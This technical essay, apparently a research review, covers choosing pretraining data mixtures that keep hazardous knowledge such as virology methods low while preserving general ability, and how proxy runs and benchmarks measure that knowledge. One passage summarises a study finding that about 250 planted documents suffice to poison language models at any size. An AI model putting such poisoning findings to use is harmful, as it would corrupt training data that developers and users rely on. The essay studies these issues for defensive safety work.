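| 0.8678 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.901 |
| 1.10 | 0.611 | 0.389 | 0 | 0.940 |
| 1.20 | 0.804 | 0.196 | 0 | 0.954 |
| 1.26 | 0.907 | 0.093 | 0 | 0.961 |
| 1.30 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.966 |
| 1.3187 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.968 |

The usual mixture isn't on this frontier. Replacing its 2 percent of virology with one percentage point each of web text and biology raises the hazard loss from 1.226 to 1.262 without changing the general loss. Raising the hazard loss further requires removing ordinary biology, and a floor of 1.30 leaves less than 3 percent of it.

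The weighted sum cannot find most of this table. For any *λ* below about 0.148 its minimum is a model trained entirely on biology, and for any *λ* above that it is one trained entirely on web text. No price produces the mixture with 9.3 percent biology. The reason is the shape of the frontier, which in this example follows the curve

general loss = 0.60 + 0.387 × (hazard loss − 0.50)^¼

This curve bends the wrong way, because each further increase in hazard loss adds less general loss than the one before. If any increase in hazard loss is worth the added general loss, the largest possible increase is too.

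Real optimizers have features that shrink or remove the jump. If the supply of text caps biology at 10 percent, the optimum of the weighted sum jumps only between 10 percent and zero, at a hazard weight of about 0.116. A KL penalty of the strength used in *Olmix* removes the jump between biology and web text, because the penalty curves upward more strongly than the hazard term curves downward. It does this by pulling every answer toward the natural mixture, however, so the developer has to tune the penalty strength and the hazard weight together without knowing in advance what hazard loss they will produce, whereas a floor lets the developer set a minimum for that loss directly.

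### When the best answer is plain removal

In the example, the optimizer sets virology methods to zero, as a filter would. Deleting the virology and scaling up the other two domains in proportion gives (0.918, 0.082, 0), with a general loss of 0.962 and a hazard loss of 1.267. This mixture passes the floor. The optimizer only adds a choice of replacement data, and its slightly larger share of biology lowers the general loss by less than 0.001.

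I suspect this is usually the case for really dangerous text, because such text is rare and probably contributes little to general ability. A developer who has isolated it well may gain very little from an optimizer.

Plain removal stops being optimal in several situations. One is when the dangerous text is unusually valuable. In the example, removal remains the best choice until virology's coefficient in the general formula falls below −1.7, where virology starts to give a higher return on the hazard budget than biology. At −2.0, the best mixture is about (0.973, 0, 0.027). The optimizer drops ordinary biology and uses *more* virology methods than before, while still meeting the floor. This would be an absurd outcome for a safety tool, so neighboring knowledge needs its own limit.

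A shortage of harmless text has a similar but milder effect. If the developer has only enough biology text for 5 percent of the mixture, part of the hazard budget is left over. Virology methods are still slightly more useful than web text, so the optimizer uses the remainder to add some, and the mixture becomes about (0.938, 0.05, 0.012). A floor permits any dangerous text that doesn't violate it, so a developer who wants none should cap its share at zero and let the optimizer choose the other shares.

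Finally, removing the dangerous material may not be enough. In the example, the floor of 1.30 also requires a large cut in ordinary biology. How soon this happens depends on how much the dangerous and harmless material overlap. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) worked out an exact answer for a simple case in *Distributional Unlearning*. They require the edited data to differ from an unwanted distribution by at least *α* and from a distribution worth keeping by at most *ε*, both measured by KL divergence. They also prove that these limits carry over, with a correction term, to the loss of any model trained optimally on the edited data, so *α* acts much like a hazard floor.

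If both distributions are bell curves of the same shape, and *K* is the divergence between them, the frontier is

*ε* = (√*α* − √*K*)² for *α* ≥ *K*

Removal damages what the developer wanted to keep only when it exceeds *K*. With *K* = 1, removal of *α* = 2 causes damage of 0.17. If the distributions are closer together, with *K* = 0.25, the same removal causes damage of 0.84. Language data are not bell curves, but hazardous virology should also be hard to remove without damaging ordinary virology, because the two are similar. A follow-up, *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026), derives the same pair of constraints from a more general condition.

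### How much a trace of dangerous text matters

The derivation is only as reliable as the exponential law, which is least reliable for domain shares near zero, where the shares of dangerous text will be. The law treats a domain's contribution to the exponent as proportional to its share, so reducing a domain from 2 percent of the mixture to 0.1 percent removes 95 percent of its contribution.

Other published laws disagree. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, proposed

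*L* = *E* + 1/(Σ *C_i p_i*^*γ_i*) + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. With an exponent *γ* of one half, cutting a domain from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would leave 22 percent of its contribution to the sum. The hazard floor would also stop being linear, and for exponents below one it would make the problem non-convex. To see why, imagine two equally dangerous domains. Mixtures that use a little of either one might both pass, while the mixture halfway between them fails, because half as much of each teaches more than all of one.

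*MixMin* (Thudi, Rovers and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that models are flexible enough, and shows that a model trained on a mixture then makes the same predictions as the weighted average of models trained on each source. The method can therefore train one model per source with little compute and find the best weights for a target by convex minimization. A floor on the average hazard loss would again be a non-convex constraint.

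The assumption also means that a small amount of text can change the loss a lot. Suppose a model trained on virology gives a dangerous fact a probability of 0.5, and a model trained on everything else gives it 0.001. With no virology in the mixture, the loss on that fact is 6.9. Adding 1% virology lowers the loss to 5.1, and adding another 1% lowers it only to 4.5.

None of this shows what happens to hazardous knowledge in practice. Shukor and colleagues fitted their law to mixtures in which every domain had a share of at least 10 percent, which is far larger than a share of one in a thousand. Deletion experiments by Allouah and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. To halve a classifier's ability to recognize spam, they had to delete 90 percent of the spam examples when they chose them at random, and 75 percent when they deleted the most distinctive examples first. Lowering a domain's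 weight is a form of random deletion. These were small classifiers, not language models, but the result suggests that cutting a dangerous domain by half would achieve much less than half of the goal.

The most accurate law, from *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, has a different flaw, which is that it cannot evaluate removing a domain completely. It models a domain's loss with two terms, one for skills the model has no room to learn and one for skills it has seen too rarely. The second term goes to infinity as the domain's share approaches zero, so the researchers had to exclude training runs that left out a domain when they fitted the formula.

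The theory behind it is still informative. It assumes that domains share their common skills and differ in their rare ones, and that a model learns skills in order of how much they reduce its loss until it runs out of capacity. If a dangerous skill is rare and appears in only one domain, lowering that domain's weight moves the skill later in this order, so the model may run out of capacity before learning it. A larger model has more capacity and may learn the skill anyway. If the skill also appears in other domains, changing the weight of one has less effect.

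Model size complicates a floor in any case. An ordinary optimizer only needs mixtures to rank in the same order at both sizes, whereas a floor requires predicting the full-size model's actual hazard loss. In the law of Shukor and colleagues, a larger model has a lower loss on everything, including dangerous text, so a mixture that meets the floor in a small proxy model can fail at full size. But the mixture affects only the second term of that law, so the difference in loss between two mixtures stays the same at every size. A developer could therefore require the hazard loss to exceed that of the usual mixture by a fixed amount, which would be safer than a fixed floor if the simple law holds. Shukor and colleagues also fitted a version in which the mixture's effect depends on model size, and it often predicted losses better.

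### Why DoReMi cannot simply be reused

DoReMi, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, takes no hazard score, so it would raise the weight of a dangerous domain that the proxy was slow to learn. If the sign of the update were reversed for domains labeled dangerous, the weight of a domain such as virology would instead shrink at every step until it reached the small minimum that DoReMi gives every domain. This would be almost the same as filtering out the domain, based entirely on a label that the developer already had. The algorithm would still not measure hazardous knowledge, so it would not account for the part that ordinary biology teaches.

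### Drawing the domains

An optimizer can separate dangerous text from harmless text only if they are in different domains. Suppose the developer in the example had a single life-science domain that was four fifths biology and one fifth virology methods. Its coefficients would be the averages, −1.18 for general loss and −1.4 for hazard loss. Meeting the floor of 1.26 would require cutting the combined domain from 10 percent of the mixture to 6.2 percent. Ordinary biology would fall from 8 percent to 5 percent, instead of rising to 9.3 percent, and some virology methods would remain.

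Existing taxonomies are much coarser than that. The 24 web topics in *Olmix* come from WebOrganizer, a taxonomy introduced in *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025). A large language model labeled web pages by 24 topics and 24 formats, and a small classifier trained to imitate it then labeled pages totaling 200 billion tokens. Biology shares the topic Science & Technology with physics, mathematics and engineering. Medicine is under Health, and industrial chemicals are under Industrial. The formats, such as academic writing and tutorials, are nearly independent of the topics, so combining them gives 576 usable cells.

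Even the cell for academic writing on science and technology would contain mostly harmless papers. If one document in a thousand resembled the virology methods in the example and the rest resembled ordinary biology, the cell's hazard coefficient would be −1.002 instead of −1.0, a difference too small for any swarm to detect.

Safety and capability also conflict directly in these domains. When Wettig and colleagues optimized the mixture for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the resulting mixture contained far more science and technology, more health and more academic writing. A hazard floor would probably lower the weights of the same domains.

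Wettig and colleagues suggest splitting Science & Technology into separate disciplines, which their method allows because a category is a written definition given to a language model. For a hazard floor, splitting by classifier score seems more useful. A developer could score every document for apparent hazard and divide the riskiest topics into bands, such as the top 0.1 percent, the next 1 percent, the next 10 percent and the rest. If the optimizer gave zero weight to the top two bands and kept the others, it would have set a filter's threshold automatically.

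This wouldn't require many more proxies. Dividing three of the 24 topics into four bands each gives 33 domains, and the rule in *Olmix* would raise the swarm from 75 proxies to 102. Small bands are hard to measure, but proxies help because they train on so little text. Each proxy in *Olmix* trains on 3 billion tokens, so a band with 1 billion tokens could make up a third of one proxy's data.

Splitting has limits. Wettig and colleagues wanted each domain to hold a reasonable share of the corpus, partly because it is easier to learn how to rebalance a small number of domains. Splitting also leaves dangerous documents that the classifier misses in the harmless bands, where the optimizer may give them more weight.

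Wettig and colleagues' study of quality filters gives a rough idea of how much domain weights can do without selecting individual documents. They measured the mixture of topics and formats that each of two filters produces, then sampled documents at random in those proportions. This reproduced 84 percent of the average accuracy gain from one filter but only 35 percent of the gain from the other, so most of the second filter's benefit came from picking the right documents within each domain. Hazardous knowledge is probably more like the second case, which is an argument for using both domain weights and a document filter. Wettig and colleagues got their best results by using the mixture to set how many tokens to take from each domain and a filter to choose which ones.

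### Margins for error

The best mixture usually lies exactly on the floor. If the errors in the hazard formula are as likely to be positive as negative, such a mixture has about an even chance of failing. The actual chance of failure is higher, because the search tends to select mixtures that look safer than they are.

The obvious remedy is to set a stricter safety target than is needed. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* gives an idea of how much stricter. On 64 models with 1 billion parameters, the exponential law's predictions for held-out mixtures were off by 0.059 on average, or 7.0 percent of the loss. The paper's own law was off by 0.034, or 1.5 percent.

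In the worked example, adding a margin of 0.059 to the floor of 1.26 gives 1.319, slightly more than even pure web text can reach. Adding 0.034 gives 1.294, which cuts ordinary biology from 9.3 to 3.8 percent. The margin removes this much biology because the virology is already gone and there is nothing else left to cut. A more accurate formula would allow a smaller margin and so preserve more harmless knowledge, which is a better reason to train extra proxies than a slightly lower general loss.

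These are average errors over ordinary domains, and a developer would want to estimate the error for the hazard formula itself. One standard technique sets the margin according to how well the swarm has measured each domain:

*A*·*p* − *z* √(*p*ᵀ*Σp*) ≥ log(*τ* − *c*)

Here *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the fitted coefficients, which describes how uncertain they are, and *z* sets the level of caution. With *z* = 1.64, the constraint holds with about 95 percent confidence if the errors follow a normal distribution and *c* is known. The problem remains convex. A domain whose effect is poorly measured uses more of the hazard budget, so the optimizer avoids it unless it is very useful.

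This covers errors in the coefficients, but a law with the wrong shape or a change in behavior at full size needs a direct test. Wang and colleagues check their predicted optimum by building the corresponding model and running the benchmarks on it. For a hazard floor, a developer could solve for the best mixture at several values of *τ* and train a few new proxies on each. The developer would then test the proxies on dangerous questions left out of the fit and, among the mixtures that meet the floor, keep the one with the lowest general loss.

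## Small-model studies: what proxy runs can predict

Researchers have directly tested whether data mixtures rank in the same order for small models as for larger ones on general skill, and the rankings mostly agree. No published study tests this for hazardous knowledge, and studies of how models learn rare facts suggest that small-model rankings can be badly wrong there. A small model may learn nothing from text that teaches a large model a great deal, so a mixture that looks safe in small proxy runs could produce a dangerous model at full size.

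### General skill ranks well

For *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model and a much smaller proxy on each of many mixtures. They ranked the mixtures at each size by average bits per byte on their 52 general tasks, then compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.896 for proxies with 30 million parameters, but only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million.

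For normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.90 means that the small and large models rank two random mixtures in the same order roughly 86 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.73, the figure is about 77 percent. A swarm of 30-million-parameter proxies can therefore find a good region of mixtures, but it will often misorder mixtures with similar scores.

RegMix reported success with 1-million-parameter proxies. Chen and colleagues found from its public code that those models had closer to 15 million parameters, a size that also did well in their own test. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* fitted formulas to RegMix's 512 proxies and checked them against held-out mixtures at sizes up to 1 billion parameters. An additive formula, with no interactions between domains, was enough to recover most of the ordering of the mixtures.

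An average over 52 tasks is easy to predict, though, because the noise in single tasks partly cancels out and most domains help with some of the tasks. A hazard score depends on a small amount of text and has much less to average over.

### Training settings can change the ranking

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a harder test to proxies. Researchers usually train every proxy with the same settings, but a company tunes the settings of its full-size model to the data it has chosen. The proxies should therefore predict which dataset is best after tuning. The study compared 23 datasets that differed in their mixture, filtering or removal of duplicates, and tuned the large models separately for each dataset. This took more than 20,000 training runs, with large models of up to 1 billion parameters. When the proxies used standard settings,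 the rank correlation between their results and those of the tuned large models was below 0.75.

The most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In one comparison, a 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on a web corpus called DCLM than on a version with more duplicates removed, but a slightly higher learning rate reversed the result.

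Wang and colleagues explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

change in validation loss ≈ −*ηa* + ½*η²b*

Here *η* is the learning rate, *a* measures how well the step lines up with the direction that would improve the validation loss, and *b* measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. Suppose one dataset has *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, and another has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 1. The first lowers the loss more at a learning rate of 0.1 (by 0.080 against 0.075), but the second lowers it more at 0.2 (by 0.14 against 0.12).

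They propose training the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. This raised the rank correlation above 0.92 for all three families of proxy models they tried. They also proved, for a simplified network, that training a wide enough model with a small enough learning rate gives the same ranking of datasets as training an infinitely wide one.

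A hazard score resembles a score on a single domain or benchmark more than an overall average. With standard settings, the correlations for individual domains and benchmarks were often near zero or negative, but the low learning rate improved nearly all of them. Six of the 23 datasets were the Pile with one domain removed, which is the kind of change a developer might make for safety.

But the remedy may not work for knowledge that a model has to memorize. Wang and colleagues say that a proxy trained this way mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the test text. Such a proxy could help a developer find domains related to dangerous questions, but it would not show whether a full-size model learns the answers. Wang and colleagues also tested only training that uses each document once, while developers often repeat scarce scientific text.

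### Rare facts have a threshold

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, in wording that varied from one showing to the next. Because the researchers had made up every fact, they could count exactly how many a model had memorized. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies in the mixture, gave these results:

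| Biographies' share of the mixture | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Increasing the model's size had a similar effect. At a fixed share, small models recalled almost nothing, while models above a critical size recalled more than 60 percent. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20 percent, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, repeating each biography about 3,000 times, and it still recalled almost none of them. The researchers found similar jumps when they measured loss instead of accuracy, and when they replaced the biographies with exercises on calculating the slope of a line.

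They explain the jump with the same idea as *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, that a model with limited capacity first learns whatever lowers its loss most, and they compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Suppose a fact comes up in a fraction *f* of the model's predictions. Storing one bit of that fact lowers the average loss by *f*. The model could instead spend the bit on ordinary web text. If the loss on web text follows the usual power law, *C* + *A*/*M*^*α* for a model with capacity *M*, the extra bit lowers it by *αA*/*M*^(*α*+1). When web text makes up nearly all of the mixture, the fact is therefore worth storing only if

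*f* > *αA*/*M*^(*α*+1)

All the biographies are equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at about the same point. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text and gains less from each further bit, so its threshold for storing the biographies is lower.

The formula also predicts how fast the threshold frequency falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues measured *α* as 0.283 on web text, which implies that the threshold is inversely proportional to model size to the power 1.283. To test this, they varied how often different groups of biographies appeared and found the rarest group that each model had learned. The measured exponent was 1.152. They saw a similar pattern in the published model families Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, where larger models generally knew facts that were less popular, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact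 appears online.

With these exponents, going from a 30-million-parameter proxy to 32 billion parameters, the size of the larger Olmo 3 model, would lower the threshold by a factor of about 3,000 to 8,000. The exact factor is a guess because it extrapolates the power law well beyond the sizes tested, but many facts that a large model learns would probably be far below a proxy's threshold.

### What a regression does with the jump

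If every proxy in a swarm is below the threshold for learning the dangerous facts, the hazard score will be the same however much dangerous text each proxy trained on. The regression will then estimate that the dangerous domain has no effect, so a hazard floor will not limit that domain's weight. The safety margin based on uncertain coefficients won't help either, because the estimate of zero will appear precise.

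Even if some proxies are above the threshold, the exponential mixing law has the wrong shape. Under that law, the first bit of useful text lowers the loss most and each further bit lowers it less. The curve in the biography experiment is flat at first and then drops, and the law can at best fit it with a roughly straight line. A straight line fitted to the results at the eight shares tested predicts 13 percent recall at a share of 25 percent, where the model recalled 0.8 percent, and 46 percent recall at a share of 45 percent, where it recalled 58 percent.

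Real text should produce a less abrupt curve. Gu and colleagues note that facts in a varied dataset have different thresholds, so the overall jump may be less sharp even if each fact still has a sharp one. A hazard score averaged over thousands of questions might therefore rise gradually. A smooth formula could describe that rise reasonably well at a given model size, but it would still have to predict where the rise begins at full size.

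The threshold also makes partial removal risky. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues took a dataset of 1.28 million biographies that a 410-million-parameter model had failed to learn when they made up a small share of the training mixture. They deleted half of the biographies at random and repeated the rest more often. The model then recalled 37 percent of the facts in the original dataset. A developer who filters out half of the dangerous papers but lets the optimizer keep the domain's weight unchanged could likewise help the model learn the rest, since it would see each remaining paper twice as often. It is safer to lower the domain's cap whenever a filter removes documents from it.

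The form of the text also matters. When Gu and colleagues added terse one-line summaries to a set of Wikipedia biographies, equal to 30 percent of the set's tokens, a model learned 20 times as many facts. A model may therefore learn more from a few condensed reference pages on a dangerous subject than their token count suggests, which is a reason to put summaries and full papers in separate domains.

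*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) also found that small models miss what large ones learn. The researchers added two artificial tasks to the training data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. This is partly because updates from common text make a small model forget what it learned from a rare example before the next one arrives, while a large model retains enough to build on. The study did not test very large models or more extreme frequencies.

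For some skills, even a 7-billion-parameter proxy would be too small. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) followed four public models through pretraining. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare entities correctly. The 13-billion-parameter model learned after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model learned after 400 billion tokens.

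Proxy models that are too small to learn the tested knowledge score near chance. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing gets about 25 percent, plus or minus about 0.7 points from luck. If every proxy in a swarm scores near 25 percent, an optimizer that looks for the lowest score is fitting noise. The loss on the correct answers is more sensitive, but it can't detect knowledge that the proxy doesn't have. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that researchers can't study an emergent behavior with proxies too small to show it.

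### Shares or document counts

Mixture optimizers and the argument about thresholds both use shares of the training data, but some evidence suggests that the absolute number of documents can matter more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) studied documents planted in pretraining data to teach a model a narrow unwanted behavior, using 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to teach the behavior, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, because the largest trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text.

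If dangerous knowledge behaves this way, a share of dangerous papers that is harmless in a proxy may be harmful at full size. Suppose these papers make up 0.001 percent of the mixture and average 1,680 tokens each, the average length of the planted documents. A proxy run of 3 billion tokens would include about 18 of them, while a full-size run of 6 trillion tokens with the same mixture would include about 36,000.

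A developer could correct for this by matching the number of dangerous tokens between the proxies and the full-size model, instead of their share of the training data. In this example, the full-size model would see 60 million tokens of dangerous papers, which is 2 percent of a proxy's training data. The swarm could vary the dangerous domain between zero and 2 percent, which would barely change the rest of the mixture. The regression could then take the number of dangerous tokens as its input.

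Souly and colleagues found that the number of examples decided the outcome and their share of the training data hardly mattered, even when the researchers halved or doubled the training data for a model of fixed size. In the biography experiments, however, the model learned almost nothing from 3,000 showings of each biography because the biographies' share of the data was too low. Storage probably explains the difference, since a single narrow behavior takes up very little of a model with 600 million parameters, whereas 320,000 biographies compete for space in a model with 70 million.

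The two results are more compatible when training data grows in proportion to model size, as it did in most of Souly and colleagues' runs. Gu and colleagues' threshold is a frequency, and multiplying it by the number of training tokens gives a count. From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the threshold frequency falls by a factor of 35 to 52, but the predicted count falls by a factor of only about 1.6 to 2.4. Neither paper makes this comparison, and they measured very different outcomes, but both suggest that matching counts would be better than matching frequencies.

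The planted documents all taught the same simple lesson, so the result doesn't show that 250 dangerous papers are enough to teach a model how to make a weapon. Dangerous knowledge consists of many separate facts, each of which might appear in only a few papers, and a model also has to combine them. The result also doesn't apply to every outcome. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model's general prediction error rises as a power of the *share* of corrupted tokens. A developer may therefore need the share of corrupted data to predict general loss, but the number of harmful documents to predict hazard.

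### Domains change in importance with scale

Even for ordinary loss, the best mixture depends on the amount of data and the size of the model. Yuan and colleagues found that a ranking of domains based on a small amount of data reversed with ten times as much. Power laws fitted to the small runs also mispredicted losses for two Pile domains, Stack Exchange and Hacker News.

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* found that the best mixtures contained more knowledge-heavy text and less mathematics and code as models grew. In a test with three model sizes, loss on mathematics fell 2.4 times as much from the smallest to the largest model as from the smallest to the middle one. For knowledge the ratio was 4.3, so a larger share of the improvement came between the middle and largest sizes. An optimizer for general skill may therefore add factual text, including dangerous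 material, at the sizes where models get better at absorbing it.

Formulas can predict some of these shifts. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* fitted its law only to runs of up to 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens, then used it to choose a mixture for a 700-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens. This mixture did better than the one that was best at the smaller scale. The capacity-aware law extrapolated across a larger gap in model size, from fits on models that use up to 150 million parameters per token to a model that uses 1.2 billion. With the mixture chosen by this law, the larger model had a weighted average benchmark score of 0.532, compared with 0.514 with a mixture optimized on small models.

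Both successes involve large domains and general abilities that small models already have to some degree. A formula can extrapolate a trend that is visible in small runs, but those runs show no trend for knowledge below the threshold.

### Adding a few larger runs

The obvious answer is to train some larger proxies. *Data Mixture Optimization* (Yen, Siah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing which ones. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score for any combination of mixture, model size and training length. The model also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from completed runs. At each step, the algorithm calculates the expected improvement over the best score so far for every possible next run, divides it by the compute that run needs, and picks the run with the highest result. A developer might begin with small,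 short runs on many mixtures and move to larger models for the promising ones. This approach is called multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization because it combines rough measurements that take little compute with accurate ones that take more.

It found good mixtures 2.6 to 3.3 times faster than methods that train only at the target size. The comparison used a simulator based on 472 real but very short training runs, with models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters.

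The runs behind the simulator also showed that much smaller models added almost nothing to predictions once there were models close in size to the target, even for ordinary loss. Yen and colleagues tried to predict the loss of 1-billion-parameter models on scientific papers from arXiv. Using half of the 1-billion-parameter runs, they explained 68 percent of the variation in the other half. Adding runs with 700-million-parameter models raised this to 92 percent, but adding all the smaller runs raised it only to 93 percent.

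For a hazard score, the method would only partly help. Its Gaussian process assumes that scores change smoothly with model size, so many identical scores from small proxies could lead it to predict with high confidence that larger models will score the same. The method might then never select the large run that would disprove this prediction. A developer should therefore set a minimum number of large runs in advance. The capacity-aware study gives some support for this, since its predictions on a limited budget were most accurate when the runs were concentrated at the smallest and largest sizes instead of spread evenly.

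One sensible design would use a swarm of small models to predict general loss over all the domains, and a few larger models to measure the hazard while varying only the suspicious domains. With five such domains, the *Olmix* rule requires 18 runs. At the 1,700 GPU-hours that Baniecki and colleagues report for a 4-billion-parameter model, these would take about 31,000 GPU-hours, or 3 percent of what it took to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. Whether 4 billion parameters is enough depends on the hazard, and a developer could find out only by training a larger model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has a greater effect on larger models, which is another reason not to rely on a single model size.

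## Measurement studies: scores for hazardous knowledge

Larger training runs help only if the score reflects hazardous knowledge. Researchers have used four kinds of score: accuracy on multiple-choice questions, loss on the correct answers, loss on held-out documents, and the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore removed knowledge. The scores that work on small proxy models are also the easiest to improve without making a model safer, so a developer probably needs different scores at different stages of the mixture search.

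### Multiple-choice accuracy

The usual hazard score is accuracy on WMDP. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports that WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the evaluator shows the model a question with four options labeled A to D, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters, and takes the most probable letter as the answer.

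Large models do well on WMDP. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78 and 86 percent on the biology questions for four large open models. EleutherAI's unfiltered model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored 53 percent after training on 550 billion tokens. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical exams instead of WMDP and found that models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for the exams to show whether filtering had worked. Even at 1.8 billion parameters, they had to pretrain on educational web pages and then fine-tune on 122,000 practice questions from other subjects. Measuring hazardous knowledge by multiple-choice accuracy therefore probably requires models with several billion parameters.

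Accuracy also depends on skill at taking tests. EleutherAI's researchers found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the WMDP biology questions right. They then showed three large models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50 and 55 percent. All three got the same 405 questions right, whereas three independent random guessers would all be right on only about 20. The researchers removed those 405 questions, which left a stricter subset of 868. Their own models scored as follows (the strong filter removed nearly twice as many documents as the weak one from the final stage of training):

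| Training data | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The shortcut questions make up less than a third of the test but account for more than half of the strong filter's effect on the total score. They also change which filter looks better. The strong filter has a lower score than the weak filter on the full test but a higher one on the stricter subset, although both differences are small enough to be due to chance. An optimizer given the full test could therefore choose mixtures largely by how well models guess.

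Removing every question that a model can answer from the options alone may be too strict. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, notes that a model may infer the missing question from the options and then answer it with real knowledge. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if models answer correctly but guess the missing question wrong. Some of the 405 discarded questions may have no shortcut by this criterion, so both subsets are worth reporting.

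An optimizer could also lower accuracy by making the model less familiar with the multiple-choice format. EleutherAI's researchers tested whether unfamiliarity explained the gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model by fine-tuning both on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the stricter subset, so it did not. But both models had already seen billions of tokens of instructions and exercises. In a swarm where that material is a separate domain, some proxies would train without it, and the optimizer might drop the exercises instead of the dangerous papers.

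EleutherAI's other remedy was a completion format, in which the model never sees the options together. The evaluator measures the probability of each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, corrects for length, and picks the most probable. This works for 1,076 of the biology questions, but the others require comparing the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. The filtered models scored at chance in this format but above chance on multiple choice, which suggests that some of their remaining multiple-choice accuracy came from comparing options.

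### Loss on the correct answer

Loss on the correct answers is more sensitive than accuracy. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses a version called task loss. The evaluator gives the model a question without answer options and computes the average loss per token on the correct answer. If the answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the task loss is (1.61 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3, or 1.53.

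This gave a clear signal in models with only 113 million parameters, where filtering out medical documents raised the loss on medical answers by 1.39. To reduce noise, Glarou and Jaggi averaged the score over four checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the last tenth of training. They used medicine because small models measurably learn some of it, and because it is closely related to biology, which a good method should leave intact. Rathi and Radford also used medicine as a stand-in, and say they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show any signal on dangerous abilities.

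At 113 million parameters, the task loss may reflect familiarity with a subject's vocabulary rather than knowledge of its facts. A model trained on some medical text will assign more probability to drug names after a question about treatment, which lowers the loss even if the model doesn't favor the right drug. An optimizer could raise the task loss by removing text that teaches this vocabulary, while leaving in a few reference pages that a full-size model would memorize.

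A partial remedy would be to compare the correct answer with the wrong ones, as the completion format does, but keep the result continuous. Suppose the average loss is 2.1 on correct answers and 2.6 on wrong ones, a margin of 0.5. A mixture with less scientific text might raise these losses to 3.1 and 3.6. The task loss would rise by 1.0, but the margin would stay the same, so the model could still distinguish correct answers from wrong ones as well as before. The margin would be noisier in small models, and it does not follow the exponential mixing law even if both losses do. A developer could therefore keep the task loss in the optimizer, where a hazard floor stays linear, and use the margin as a check.

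The choice of questions also affects the score, because many WMDP answers are long and consist mostly of harmless words, which dilute it. *RepSelect* (2026), another unlearning paper, started from a version of the biology questions without duplicates or tests of skill, and kept only the 189 with answers shorter than 60 characters. These should suit task loss much better than the full set, though they are too few to cover the subject.

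### Loss on held-out documents

The easiest score to compute is corpus loss, the average loss on documents about the unwanted subject that were outside the training data. It works at any model size. Rathi and Radford computed it on PubMed articles for models with as few as 61 million parameters, after removing tokens unrelated to medicine so ordinary prose wouldn't dominate the average.

Corpus loss has the weakest connection to what a model could tell an attacker, as an experiment by Glarou and Jaggi shows. They took the 113-million-parameter model trained on filtered data and fine-tuned it on PubMed articles. Its loss on other PubMed articles fell to the unfiltered model's level after about 130,000 tokens, or roughly three training steps. Its loss on medical answers did not fall, and was 1.36 above the unfiltered model's before the fine-tuning and 1.39 above it afterward. The three steps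 presumably taught the model the style of medical papers but little medicine. If most of the difference in corpus loss between two mixtures comes from style, an optimizer can raise the loss by removing harmless papers written in the same style as hazardous ones.

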